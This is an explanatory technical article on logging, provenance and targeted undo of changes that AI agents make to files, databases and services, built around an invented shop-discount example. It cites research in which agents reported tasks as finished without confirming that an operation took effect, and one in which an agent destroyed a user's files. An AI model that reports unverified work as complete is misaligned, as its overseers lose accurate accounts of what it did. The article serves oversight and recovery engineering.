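# Action logs and provenance tracking for reconstructing and reversing what an AI agent changed

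## What an agent changes and what a record of it must hold

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as editing files, running commands, writing to databases and calling online services. An action log is an append-only record of those actions, meaning that software adds new entries but never rewrites old ones. Provenance tracking links actions to data, so that someone who finds a wrong price or a broken file can trace it back to the step that produced it and forward to whatever used it. People who use these records to clean up after an agent usually want targeted reversal, which means undoing chosen changes by one agent or run while keeping everyone else's later work.

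Most of the techniques for repairing what agents break are not new. Vanlightly's *Remediation* identifies journaling, versioned data and append-only logs as foundations for such repair, and databases and file systems have long used all three. Research on agents has mostly focused on other problems. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 435 works bearing on agents that keep information between sessions. They found more about accumulating and retrieving that information than about recovering from errors in it, and they call rollback the rarest capability.

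### How an agent acts

The model in an AI agent acts only through another program. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a Claude model outputs a structured request, another program runs the operation, and the result is added to the conversation. The request, known as a tool call, consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments. The program around the model, known as the harness, sends it the user's instruction and a list of available tools, carries out any call the model returns, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where a single instruction can lead to hundreds of calls before the model writes a closing message.

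Bolin shows the entries that one round adds to the conversation. One holds the tool's name (`shell`), the command (`cat README.md`), the working directory and an identifier. Another holds the same identifier and the command's output. Every harness has the beginnings of an action log because the model needs these pairs for its next step. But the conversation is a poor archive, because Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items when it grows too long.

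Cutting an agent's conversation back to the moment before a mistake does not undo the changes the mistake made outside the conversation. *Revisable by Design* (2026) splits an agent's state into its context and the changes it has made to the outside world. It treats the context as data that can always be truncated, whereas whether an outside change can be rolled back depends on the action that caused it.

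How much the harness can record depends heavily on the tool. The harness implements the built-in file tool itself. In OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, each call names one path and one operation (create, update or delete). Calls that create or update a file also include a diff, which lists the lines to add and remove. The developer's code applies the diff and reports `completed` or `failed`. That code can copy the file first, and OpenAI suggests that developers consider doing so. The copy matters most for deletions, because the call includes the file's path but not its content.

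A shell command can start any program on the machine, and that program can start others. The harness receives the command and its printed output, so it can miss changes that these programs make to files. With checkpointing switched on, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents backs up a file before its Write, Edit or NotebookEdit tools change it. But a rewind does not undo an edit by `sed -i`, a shell command that alters files in place, unless one of the built-in tools had modified the same file. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, describes the same gap and recommends version control for permanent history.

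### Request, result and effect

A record may capture the request (what the model asked for), the reported result (what the tool returned) and the effect (what actually changed in a file, row, resource or message store). People often take a log of requests and results for a log of effects. One short command is enough to separate them:

`mv prices.csv old`

If `old` is a directory, `mv` moves the file into it. If nothing called `old` exists, `mv` renames the file. If `old` is an ordinary file, `mv` replaces it, and its previous contents are lost. Under the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems (The Open Group, *mv*), a successful run writes nothing to standard output and returns exit status 0 in all three cases. A log of only the command and its exit status therefore doesn't show whether a file was lost. To determine that, a reader must know what `old` was before the command ran. Vanlightly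 recounts a case in which Google's Gemini CLI agent destroyed a user's files by moving them to a directory it had failed to create.

Online services add a further difficulty because a reply may not show whether an operation took effect. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in twelve simulated tasks, such as submitting a refund or creating a purchase order. The first call of the crucial operation returned a status like "pending". The operation had taken effect in one version of the simulated world but not in the other, and everything the agent could see up to that point was identical. Fifteen open-weight models received this reply in 310 episodes. In 235 of them, the agent neither successfully checked the affected item nor successfully retried the operation, yet it submitted its work as finished in 214 of those. The operation had not taken effect in 116 of the 235, and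 none of those 116 reached the goal.

These models were small enough to run on a single computer, and stronger ones may well check more often. But the reply is ambiguous regardless of the model, so a log of the call and its reply would be the same whether or not the refund was made.

A person or program has to observe the effect separately. *MobileGym* (2026), a simulated phone for testing agents, compares the complete state before and after a run and reports every change outside the task's expected outcome, such as a message nobody asked for. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) combines a before-and-after comparison with a trace of the execution. It was tested on 300 changes to an agent's own harness, each with a declaration that deliberately left out at least one effect, and it detected every omission. Both systems could inspect an entire modelled world, but a business has its files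 on one machine, its prices in a database and its messages with an outside company, and no single snapshot covers them all.

### The discount example

In an invented example, an online shop tells an agent to cut prices by 10% on its 200 clearance products. The agent edits a pricing file with the built-in file tool, then runs a script named `reprice.sh` through the shell. The script reads the pricing file and updates 1,200 rows in the product database, because the rule the agent wrote in the file matches 1,000 products besides the intended 200. The agent then uploads the new price list to cloud storage and posts a chat message announcing the discount. Before anyone notices the mistake, staff edit 30 of the 1,000 wrongly changed rows during their ordinary work.

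The harness's log for the central step may contain only the command `./reprice.sh` and exit status 0, neither of which shows that the script changed 1,200 rows in a database.

The shop wants to keep 200 discounts and return 970 rows to their old prices. The other 30 rows need a closer check so that the repair does not undo changes made by staff. The price list has to match the corrected database, and the people who read the chat message need a correction.

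### Why targeted reversal needs a record

One remedy requires almost no knowledge of what the agent did. According to the documentation of PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, an administrator can start from a full backup and replay the database's own log up to a chosen moment. The shop would need to know only a time shortly before the run. But this method can restore only an entire cluster, meaning all the databases that one server manages. The shop would also lose every order and stock change made since that time, along with the 30 staff edits and the 200 correct discounts.

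*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) showed on a small scale how restoring a backup can erase later work. An agent edited a text file, and a second writer then changed a separate paragraph. Restoring the whole saved file erased the second writer's work in all four variants of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the second writer's in all four. Sah and colleagues found the same problem with configuration changes. In 300 attempts, restoring a full snapshot never undid the unwanted change while keeping the later one. Restoring only the values that the unwanted change had touched worked in all 300 attempts when the later change was in a different part of the configuration, but in only 159 of 300 when both changes were inside the same container, such as one ordered list. Restoring a whole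 backup still works well if nothing worth keeping has changed since it was made, but that is seldom true for long in a system that is in regular use.

*Baseline* (2025), a work on versioning data, defines the alternative. Undoing a past operation should produce the state that would exist if that operation had never happened but all the later ones had. Trying to reach that state in the shop's database shows what the record must contain.

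The record first needs a list of the changed items. The command names none of the 200 products in the instruction. A search for recently modified rows would return the agent's correct changes along with its wrong ones, and any other rows staff had changed that day.

The record must also hold earlier values, because the new state alone is generally not enough to restore the old one. Sah and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, after which the configuration contains only 60. Undoing the change requires a saved copy of the 30. The record must also show whether the setting existed before the change, since undoing the creation of a setting means deleting it. In their notation, *s* is the state before a change *m*, and *m*(*s*) is the state after it. Recovery is a function *u*(*m*(*s*), *w*(*s*), *R*), where *w*(*s*) is what the system captured before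 the change and *R* is a set of receipts for anything the change created, such as an open network connection.

Even a uniform 10% price cut cannot be reliably reversed by dividing each new price by 0.9, because the new prices were rounded to the cent. Products priced at $19.95 and $19.96 both become $17.96, and dividing gives $19.96 for both.

Asking a model to reconstruct the old content has a similar weakness. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) changed the instructions of a simulated airline-service agent and then undid the changes. Writing back a saved copy returned the agent's task outcomes to within ordinary run-to-run variation. Three undos that a system generated without the saved copy did not. After those, the share of tasks whose outcomes matched the original was about 16 percentage points lower than when nothing had changed. The experiment was small, with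 three such undos tested on 30 tasks, but its result agrees with the arithmetic.

The third requirement, knowing who has written to an item since the agent did, matters for the 30 edited rows. Under the *Baseline* definition, undoing a write should have no effect if someone has since overwritten the same value. A program can approximate this by restoring the old price only where the row still holds the price the agent set. Waghmare and Sufi tried such a conditional update on a small database. It restored the target row when later edits had touched other rows. When someone had changed the same row, it matched nothing and left the later value in place. The check needs both the old value and the agent's new one. It can still wrongly undo a price that a member of staff reviewed and deliberately set to the number the agent had chosen. Only a record of who wrote what, and when, would show that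 decision.

Finally, an agent's changes can affect whatever people or programs derived from the changed items. The uploaded price list came from the database, but correcting the database rows does not correct the list. Without links from each source to what was derived from it, the safe course is to rebuild everything. *REVISE* (2026) measures the work redone in agent workflows when a request changes partway through. The system redid 50% of the active work with complete provenance, 81.7% with half the provenance, and 100% with none. The final results were correct each time, so missing provenance in that setting led to extra work but not errors. A shop that does not know a price list exists, however, will not rebuild it, and the error will remain.

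Restoring the prior state cannot undo every consequence of a change. In Wang and Qi's experiment, the changes altered the outcomes of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation while they were live, and a rollback cannot repair outcomes already delivered. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the prior state, existing authority to write it back, and no outside party who has seen or acted on the change. An action log can meet only the first. If a customer has bought at the wrong price, the shop needs a compensating action, such as a refund or an apology, that offsets the change without erasing it.

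### The fields of a usable record

Waghmare and Sufi ask that a statement about recovery identify the affected state, the authority of whoever acts, the saved information, the recovery action and the conditions under which that action works. The shop needs seven fields to record a single change.

The record should keep actor and authority separate, though they are easy to merge. The database may record only a login that the agent shares with a nightly job, so the actor field needs to identify the agent's run as well as the account. Authority is the instruction or permission behind the change. In the example, the agent's account had permission to write all 1,200 rows, but the instruction covered only 200. Comparing the instruction with the list of targets exposes the error. The cause field links each changed row to the script, and the script to the faulty edit of the pricing file. Without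 it, an investigator has 1,200 price changes and no explanation.

| Field | What it holds | Invented entry for one wrongly discounted product |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The agent, its run and the account it used | Pricing agent, run 41, account `shop_batch` |
| Authority | The instruction and permission behind the change | Sales manager's instruction: 10% off clearance products; account may write prices |
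| Time | When the change took effect, and its place in the order of writes | 14:02:07, before any staff edit to this row |
| Target | The exact item, down to the field within it | Product database, row 5310, price |
| Old value | The value before, or a note that the item did not exist | 19.95 |
| New value | The value after, or a note that the item no longer exists | 17.96 |
| Cause | The tool call, and any earlier change that led to it | `./reprice.sh`, reading the pricing file after the agent's edit |

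## Choosing what to store: old values, commands or inverse actions

Most fields in the shop's record are short. The old value can be as large as the item itself, and the change usually destroys it, so whoever builds the record must decide before the agent runs what will make an undo possible. One choice is a before-image, a copy of the item just before the change, usually stored with an after-image of the item just after it. Another is a command log, which holds the instructions that ran but not the values they replaced. The remaining choice is a prepared inverse action, an operation written in advance that takes the change back. For the shop's four changes, the choices look like this:

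| Change | Before-image | Command log | Prepared inverse action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to the pricing file | The file's earlier text | The edit call with its diff | The same diff with added and removed lines swapped |
| 1,200 price updates | 1,200 old prices | `./reprice.sh`, or the SQL statement it sent | 1,200 updates, each setting one old price |
| Upload of the price list | The previous list | The upload request | An upload of the previous list |
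| Chat message | A note that no message existed | The request to post | A request to delete the message |

Deleting the chat message does not replace the correction that its readers need.

### How databases undo an unfinished change

Database engineers faced this choice long before agents existed, because a server can crash halfway through a transaction, a group of changes that must take effect together or not at all. In 1992 Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, in *ARIES*, described a recovery method, developed at IBM, that later work treats as the standard. The database appends a record to its log for every change. For one row of the price cut, the main fields might look like this, with invented values:

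| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Log sequence number (position in the log, always rising) | 812 |
| Type | Update |
| Transaction | T9 |
| Previous record of the same transaction | 811 |
| Page (the block of storage that holds the row) | Products, page 64 |
| Undo part | Row 5310, price 19.95 |
| Redo part | Row 5310, price 17.96 |

The undo part here is a before-image, and the redo part is an after-image. Both cover only the changed field, which saves space when rows are wide. The pointer to the previous record lets the database trace one transaction backward without reading the changes made by others. A log of agent actions needs a similar link between the changes made in one run.

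An undo is a series of changes, and the server may crash partway through. Suppose a transaction logged changes 1, 2 and 3, and the database has just undone change 3. ARIES appends a compensation record to the log, which describes the undo and points to the record of change 2, the next one to undo. After a crash, the database follows that pointer and continues with change 2. It never undoes change 3 again, and it never undoes a compensation record. Mohan and colleagues report that several other systems could undo the same change repeatedly, or undo an undo, and that this had caused severe problems for customers. Writing an old price back twice is harmless if nobody has changed it in between, but refunding a customer twice does harm. A shop that repairs 970 rows should log each repair this way, so that an interrupted job resumes where it stopped.

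ARIES can also log an operation, such as "add 5 to field 3 of record 15", instead of the old and new values, and undo it by subtracting 5. This works better than a before-image for quantities that several people raise and lower. If an agent wrongly removes 5 units from a stock count of 100 and a customer then buys 2, the count is 93. Restoring the before-image of 100 would erase the sale, whereas adding 5 gives the correct count of 98.

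ARIES rolls back unfinished transactions, but the shop's script had finished and its transaction had committed, making the changes permanent. Waghmare and Sufi had the same problem with a SQLite tool. Both of their test updates committed before the tool returned, so a later rollback command had no open transaction to act on. The shop therefore has to keep the undo part for longer than the database needs it, either in its own table or through change data capture, which can supply old and new row values if the database is set up to record them.

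### What a command log saves

Malviya, Weisberg and colleagues (2014), in *Rethinking main memory OLTP recovery*, argued that logging values had become too slow for fast databases. They tested command logging in VoltDB, an in-memory database. Each VoltDB transaction is a stored procedure, a program that developers register with the database in advance, so a log entry needs little more than the procedure's name and parameters. After a crash, the database loads its last snapshot and runs the logged commands again. VoltDB's *Chapter 15. Command Logging and Recovery* still describes this design.

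On TPC-C, a standard benchmark that simulates order processing, command logging gave 1.5 times the throughput of an ARIES-style log adapted for in-memory databases, but recovery was slower. *Recovery Algorithms for In-memory OLTP Databases* (Malviya, 2012), a thesis on the same comparison, reports that the ARIES-style log took up about ten times as much space per TPC-C transaction, but the database replayed it about 1.5 times as fast. On a simpler benchmark, in which each transaction records one telephone vote, command logging reached about 95,000 transactions per second against 80,000 for the ARIES-style log. Recovery ran at about 100,000 transactions per second with the command log and 500,000 with the ARIES-style log, because replaying commands repeats all the original work.

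The size of the log records explains only part of the difference in speed. When Malviya cut the ARIES-style records to at most 50 or 100 bytes per transaction, throughput rose only slightly, which suggests that the processor time spent building the records also slows the system. The gap shrinks when transactions do more other work. With 1 millisecond of extra computation in each transaction, the ARIES-style log was less than 5% slower on the voting benchmark and about 12% slower on TPC-C. With 10 milliseconds, it was about 1% slower on the voting benchmark and under 2% slower on TPC-C. An agent often waits seconds for its model between tool calls, so saving old values will rarely slow it noticeably. A bulk job that the agent starts can still write at full database speed, so the slowdown is worth measuring there.

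These experiments concern crash recovery, which aims to restore every committed change. The shop wants to remove some committed changes, and a command log is much less suited to that. VoltDB keeps a separate list of compensating actions in memory so it can cancel a transaction midway, but discards the list when the transaction ends. To remove an older command, an administrator would have to restore a snapshot and rerun everything since then except that command. According to Malviya, correct replay requires a snapshot with no half-finished transactions and an order of commands equivalent to the original one. The log must also include every other writer's commands. Even then, the rerun might record an order at full price when the customer had placed it at the discounted price.

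An agent's commands are also less self-contained than stored procedures. The effect of `./reprice.sh` depends on the pricing file, the version of the script and the rows in the database when it runs, so rerunning it a week later could change different products.

### The price cut in cents

Suppose the script sent the database this statement, in which the pattern was meant to match "clearance" but also matches tags such as "clear glass":

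`UPDATE products SET price = ROUND(price * 0.9, 2) WHERE tag LIKE 'clear%';`

The statement is 74 bytes. In Malviya's TPC-C tests, most ARIES-style records were smaller than 115 bytes, and 1,200 records of 115 bytes would need about 138 kilobytes. That is nearly 1,900 times the size of the statement but still less than a typical phone photograph. If the shop saved whole rows with long product descriptions, the total might reach a few megabytes. Storage space becomes a serious problem only with large files, whole databases or very frequent changes. Before-images may also contain personal data, which limits how long the shop should keep them.

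Those 138 kilobytes hold information that no formula can recover. The cut reduces 995 cents to 895.5 and 996 cents to 896.4, and both round to 896, just as $19.95 and $19.96 both became $17.96. This happens throughout the price range because the cut maps every ten consecutive prices to nine. With halves rounded up, each price ending in 5 cents ends up the same as the price one cent above it.

A change has an exact inverse only if no two earlier states lead to the same later state. When two do, saving information about the earlier state removes the ambiguity. Here, one extra bit per product would be enough to show whether the old price ended in 5 or 6. But the repair would then depend on knowing the exact formula and rounding rule, and saving a few bytes is not worth that risk. Overwriting loses even more information, because a command that sets every price to $5 turns all earlier prices into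 the same number.

Before-images of each row also record which rows were changed. The statement alone is not a reliable record of this, because its pattern will match different rows if staff later retag some products.

### Inverse actions usually need old values too

Undoing some changes requires writing back more than one value. *Baseline* gives the example of deleting an element from a structured document. The inverse has to reinsert the element in the right place and then restore its contents, and both steps depend on the document's state before the deletion.

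In *CoAgent* (2026), a system that lets several agents work on the same live services, developers write each tool in three parts. `prepare` runs immediately before the action and saves what the inverse will need, `exec` makes the change, and `reverse` is a script that restores the earlier state. For a command that deletes a database, `prepare` saves a full copy of the database's structure and rows, since nobody can reconstruct them afterwards. For a command that changes how many copies of a program are running, it saves only the earlier number. In both cases, the saved material is a before-image with instructions for using it.

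*CoAgent* clears the data it stores for undoing actions when the session that owns it commits. This suits its purpose of resolving conflicts between agents while they work, but anyone who discovers a mistake the next day could no longer use that data to reverse it. Calls that send external mail or make payments have no `reverse` part, and the system holds them back until every agent ahead of the caller in a fixed order has finished.

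Inverse scripts can also be wrong, and a mistake may go unnoticed until someone needs the script. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented way to undo a commit in Git, a version-control system. It worked in ordinary cases, but when the commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, the undo restored the files and lost the markers of the unfinished merge. If a colleague had committed in the meantime, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. This happened because the command goes back one step from the latest commit, whoever made it. An inverse action should therefore name the exact item and the version it expects to find.

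### Saving the old value at the moment of the change

A before-image is reliable only if nobody can change the item between the copy and the write. Suppose the shop's program copies a price of $24.00 into its log. A member of staff then raises the price to $26.00, and the SQL statement cuts it to $23.40. The log now contains an old value of $24.00 and a new value of $23.40. If the shop later reverses the change, it will restore $24.00 and erase the staff member's increase. Checking first that the row still holds the agent's price won't catch the error, because the staff member changed the price before the agent did.

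The safest remedy is to lock the row, copy the old price to a log table, write the new price and commit, all in one transaction. The lock stops other writers from changing the row until the commit, and the transaction ensures that the log entry and the price change either both survive a crash or both disappear. If the program saves them separately, a crash between the two saves can leave a price change with no log entry, or a log entry for a change that never happened.

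ARIES follows related rules inside the database. The undo part of a log record must reach durable storage before the changed data overwrites the old version there. The database also briefly locks the page while it appends the record, so that the log lists changes to that page in the order they happened.

The shop cannot include an outside service in its own database transaction, but many services give each item a version number and accept a write only if that number has not changed. The program reads the item at version 7, saves the content and then sends a write that applies only if the item is still at version 7. If someone else has changed the item, the service rejects the write and the program starts again with a fresh copy. Without locks or version checks, making the copy immediately before the write leaves less time for another change, but one can still occur. *CoAgent* avoids the problem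 by assuming that every change to shared state passes through its registered tools. That assumption would fail if staff edited prices on an administration page.

### What agent systems save today

OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, saves before-images of files. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes its operation log, where each entry contains the type of operation, the file's path, a time, an identifier and the file's earlier content. The undo command reverses the latest entry by deleting a file that the agent created or restoring one that it changed or deleted. OpenDev keeps the last 50 operations in memory and also writes them to disk, but it carries on if a write fails. This design is sensible for quick corrections by one programmer but too weak for an incident record, because the copy on disk may have gaps. The entries also lack an after-image,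 which a later repair would need in order to check whether anyone else has edited the file since.

Bui acknowledges that the log, like Anthropic's checkpoints, misses the side effects of shell commands, such as a package installer rewriting a project's list of dependencies. OpenDev therefore also saves a snapshot of the project folder to a separate hidden Git repository at every step that modifies files. In the shop, the operation log would cover the edit to the pricing file, but neither the log nor the snapshots would cover the 1,200 database rows.

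*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes a broader rule. A component called Chronicle takes a snapshot of the affected resource before any action that the system classes as destructive or irreversible, including file overwrites, deletions and database writes. Identifying that resource in advance can be difficult. A call to delete a file includes the file's name, but the command `./reprice.sh` doesn't identify the database or the rows it will change. The paper's main result is that the system blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks, which doesn't measure how well Chronicle restores what it saved.

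A log can save a before-image by reference instead of copying the data. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system whose log entries hold a reference to where each file's earlier content is stored. The reference also shows whether the file previously existed. Entries are therefore small, but the system must keep the old content for as long as an entry refers to it.

### Are actions either reversible or irreversible?

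It is tempting to avoid much of this work by saving old values only for irreversible actions. *Revisable by Design* offers a formal version of the distinction, with four classes:

- Idempotent actions do not change the outside world. Reading a file is an example.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. If *a*⁻¹ is the inverse of *a*, running *a* and then *a*⁻¹ is the same as doing nothing: exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id.
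- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can produce an acceptable state, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost.

A task's reversibility ratio is the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. The paper treats this ratio as known before the task begins. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, users changed their request partway through a task. An algorithm that used the tools' classes to undo work only from the earliest conflicting action onward scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.17 for restarting. It discarded 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for restarting. The tools were simulated and their classes were already assigned, so the experiment shows that correct classes are useful but not how to assign them to real tools.

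The paper's examples suggest that this is hard. It calls setting a flag reversible because one can unset it. But if the flag was already set, setting it changes nothing, and unsetting it afterwards does not restore the original state. Creating a file has the same problem if it replaces an existing file. The formula for idempotent actions, exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*), is also too loose. Deletion satisfies it, because deleting a file twice has the same effect as deleting it once. Only the accompanying requirement that the world stays unchanged rules deletion out.

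Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 real tools, from 20 servers that offer tools to agents, into five classes ranging from "no effect" to "irreversible". In a review of a sample, the reviewer's ratings matched the original labels for only 75 of 148 tools. That figure is not a reliable error rate, because the reviewer was one of the two authors and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. Some of the disagreements came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could perform the recovery, which can't be determined from a tool's name.

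Their experiments give stronger evidence against fixed labels. The tool that updates SQLite rows is labeled "irreversible", but the experimenters restored the old row when they had saved its values first. Closing a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box was recoverable in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Even a successful restoration may leave differences. Creating and then deleting one kind of SQLite table left an empty internal table behind. *AgentRewind* (2026), which rewinds an agent's workspace from snapshots, does not restore empty folders or most file permissions. Whether such differences matter depends on what the system's owner needs back.

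Whether an action meets the three conditions for exact restoration depends on its circumstances, so a fixed label cannot replace checking them. A few cases are clear in advance, such as a message that outsiders have read. In most others, whoever builds the record helps determine the action's class by choosing what to save.

### A decision rule

For each tool that can change something, the builder can work through these steps in order:

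1. If the program can identify the affected items, save each item's old and new values in the same transaction as the change, or under a version check. For large items, save a reference to an earlier version that the system will keep.
2. If several writers add to and subtract from the same quantity, save the exact amount of the change and reverse it with the opposite amount.
3. If writing values back is not enough, prepare an inverse action, store the old values it needs with it, and test it in the conditions in which someone would use it.
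4. If the only option is a command log, count the change as recoverable only if a consistent snapshot and a complete, ordered log of every writer's commands exist, and someone has tested the replay.
5. If none of these is possible, or if saving the old value fails, treat the action as irreversible. Stop and ask a person before going ahead, and plan the compensating action first.

The builder should always log the command, because it helps explain why the values changed. Waghmare and Sufi's test system withheld an edit when it could not save the file's earlier content. For the shop, the same rule would mean refusing to run `reprice.sh` until the script saves the old prices.

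## Building an append-only event log of agent actions

The saved prices are of little use if nobody can tell which run changed them or what led to the change. An event log provides this information by keeping every step of a run in one ordered list. Business software has used this design, called event sourcing, for more than twenty years.

*Event Sourcing* (Fowler, 2005) describes a program that records every change to its state as an event and stores the events in the order it applied them. In Fowler's example, an ordinary ship-tracking program stores only where each ship is now, while an event-sourced one also stores that the *King Roy* left San Francisco and later arrived in Hong Kong. The program can use those events to rebuild its current state after losing it, work out where a ship was on a past date, or correct a wrong event and recompute everything that followed.

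Fowler lets the designer choose whether the log or the current state is the authoritative record. Microsoft's *Event Sourcing Pattern* requires it to be the log. By that standard, the shop's product database is not event-sourced, because staff change prices in it directly. The agent's own state can be event-sourced because every instruction, model reply and tool result passes through the harness.

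To make changes reversible, a log needs more than the order of events. As Fowler notes, an event that overwrites a value must also store the previous value or the difference between the old and new values.

### An event schema

Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, presents ActiveGraph, an open-source system that runs agents from an event log. Each event has an identifier, a type, an actor, a pointer to the event that caused it, a time and a payload. In a similar format, the shop's event for the price changes might look like this:

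```json
{
  "id": "e5",
  "type": "rows.changed",
  "actor": "shop_batch",
  "caused_by": "e4",
  "occurred": "14:02:07",
  "recorded": "14:02:08",
  "payload": {
    "table": "products",
    "field": "price",
    "row_count": 1200,
    "values": "price_log, entries 1-1200",
    "values_hash": "7be1..."
  }
}
```

A program uses the type to determine how to read the payload. Each identifier is one higher than the last, so identifiers give the order of entries even when two have the same clock time. The event has two times, as in Fowler's sample code, because the harness detects the price changes only when it reads the price log after the script has finished. The old and new prices stay in that log, and the event holds a reference to them.

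Most of the discount run fits into eight events:

| Event | Type | Actor | Caused by | Occurred | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | `instruction.received` | Sales manager | None | 14:00:10 | 10% off the 200 clearance products |
| e2 | `call.intended` | Pricing agent, run 41 | e1 | 14:01:30 | Edit the pricing file; the diff |
| e3 | `call.finished` | Harness | e2 | 14:01:31 | Completed; references to the file's old and new text |
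| e4 | `call.intended` | Pricing agent, run 41 | e3 | 14:02:05 | Run `./reprice.sh` |
| e5 | `rows.changed` | Account `shop_batch` | e4 | 14:02:07 | 1,200 prices; reference to old and new values |
| e6 | `call.finished` | Harness | e4 | 14:02:08 | Exit status 0 |
| e7 | `call.intended` | Pricing agent, run 41 | e6 | 14:02:40 | Upload the price list |
| e8 | `call.finished` | Harness | e7 | 14:02:42 | Uploaded; identifiers of the old and new versions |

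The chat message adds another pair of events, and each model call needs a pair for its request and response.

Someone who finds a wrong price in row 5310 can look up the row in the price log to find e5, then follow the pointers back through the script and the file edit to the sales manager's instruction. The diff in e2 contains the faulty rule. Each pointer identifies the event that triggered a later one, but not all the data that the later step used. Event e7 doesn't show that the price list came from the rows in e5, so that link needs its own record.

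### Intent before the call, outcome after it

The harness writes two records for each tool call, an intent before the call and an outcome after it. If it wrote only one record, after the call returned, a crash while `reprice.sh` was running would leave no sign of the script in the log, even though 1,200 prices might have changed. The intent must reach durable storage before the harness makes the call, just as ARIES saves the undo part of a change before the new data overwrites the old.

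*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe et al., 2026) describes agents built at Meta around this rule. One component queries the model and appends the action it proposes to a shared log. Other components check the proposal and append votes, another appends a decision to commit or abort, and an Executor carries out only the committed actions and appends their results. *L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that works in a similar order. A single process appends to the log and stores each batch of records before it sends out anything those records authorize, such as a model call or a message.

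For most agents, the extra writing takes little storage or time. In a 30-second LogAct task, the log grew to about 80 kilobytes, 70 of which were the harness's standing instructions to the model, and waiting for the model took most of the time.

A recorded intent does not prove that the action happened. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a service that decides whether an agent may make a tool call and saves each decision before it answers. Shaw sent the service 155,946 requests while crashing, freezing or slowing its parts. In 287 cases the service recorded a decision but the client received no answer, and another 4,548 answers arrived after a two-second deadline. A client set to refuse unanswered calls would not have executed any of these calls, so an auditor would be wrong to count their records as executed calls.

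### A crash between the two records

Suppose the harness crashes just after writing e4 and restarts a minute later. Its log ends with an intent to run the script but no outcome. The script may never have started, it may have finished with only its exit status lost in the crash, or it may still be running because its process survived the crash. The log is identical in all three cases, so the harness has to check the database.

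It must not simply run the script again. If the first run committed, a second would cut row 5310 from $17.96 to $16.16. A safer procedure has these steps:

1. Check whether the script's process or its database transaction is still open. If so, wait for it to end or stop it.
2. Count the price-log entries that carry the identifier e4, which the harness passed to the script when it started. Prices and log entries share one transaction, so the count is either 1,200 or zero.
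3. Append the missing outcome, and mark it as reconstructed from the price log.
4. Try again only if the count is zero.

Outside services are harder to check, because a request that timed out may still take effect later. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on six simulated services. When a write had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked for the write before retrying, and duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes. When the timed-out request took effect 90 seconds later, the same models duplicated the write in 56% of episodes, because they checked too early, found nothing and retried. Waiting before the check works only if the service has a known limit on how late a request can take effect. When Li drew the delays from a range of 40 seconds to two hours, a policy of waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of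 episodes.

An idempotency key, a unique value attached to a request, solves this problem. A service that supports such keys carries out at most one request per key and answers any repeat with the original result. Four of the models duplicated late-arriving writes in 61% of episodes under the services' ordinary rules, but in 9% when every write accepted a key. All the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key on the retry. The harness should therefore generate the key itself, store it in the intent and reuse it after a crash. In the shop, the key would go in e7, if the storage service accepts one.

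LogAct leaves more of the recovery to the model. After a restart, the Executor appends an entry recording the interruption, and the model proposes steps to inspect the environment and finish or undo the work. In one test, an agent computing file checksums resumed without repeating any work, but repeating a checksum would have been harmless. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a clean recovery. A fixed check, like the count of price-log entries, is better where one exists.

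### Replay

Replay computes a state from the log. In programming terms it is a fold, which applies the same function to each event in turn:

*s*(*i*) = *f*(*s*(*i* − 1), *e*(*i*))

Here *e*(*i*) is the *i*-th event, *s*(*i*) is the state after it, and *s*(0) is the starting state. To find out what information the agent had before it ran the script, an investigator replays e1 to e3 and the model calls between them.

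During a replay, the function must not repeat any outside action. Fowler sends every outside call through a gateway, a piece of code that sends nothing out during a replay. The gateway also stores the answer to each query and returns it during replay, because the answers affect what happens next. If a program looked up an exchange rate on 5 December, a replay on 20 December needs the rate from 5 December. An agent's harness has to store and reuse the model's answers in the same way, since a model may answer the same prompt differently the second time.

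ActiveGraph looks up recorded responses by hash, a short value computed from data that in practice changes whenever the data changes. It stores each model response under a hash of the whole request, including the messages, the model's name and the available tools. It stores each tool response under the tool's name and a hash of the arguments. When a replay produces a request with the same hash, ActiveGraph returns the recorded response instead of making a new call.

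A key built from the tool's name and arguments can't distinguish two identical calls. If the shop's agent reads the price in row 5310 before and after the script runs, the same call returns $19.95 and then $17.96. The shop can tell the responses apart by also storing each one under the identifier of its intent.

Recorded responses are not enough if the rest of the program behaves differently each time. Nakajima sets rules, called a determinism contract, for the code that reacts to events. That code may not directly read the clock, generate random numbers or create new identifiers. It must do all its reading and writing through the framework's own model and tool functions, and it may not depend on global data that changes between events. Nothing enforces the contract while the agent is running, so violations are discovered only during replay.

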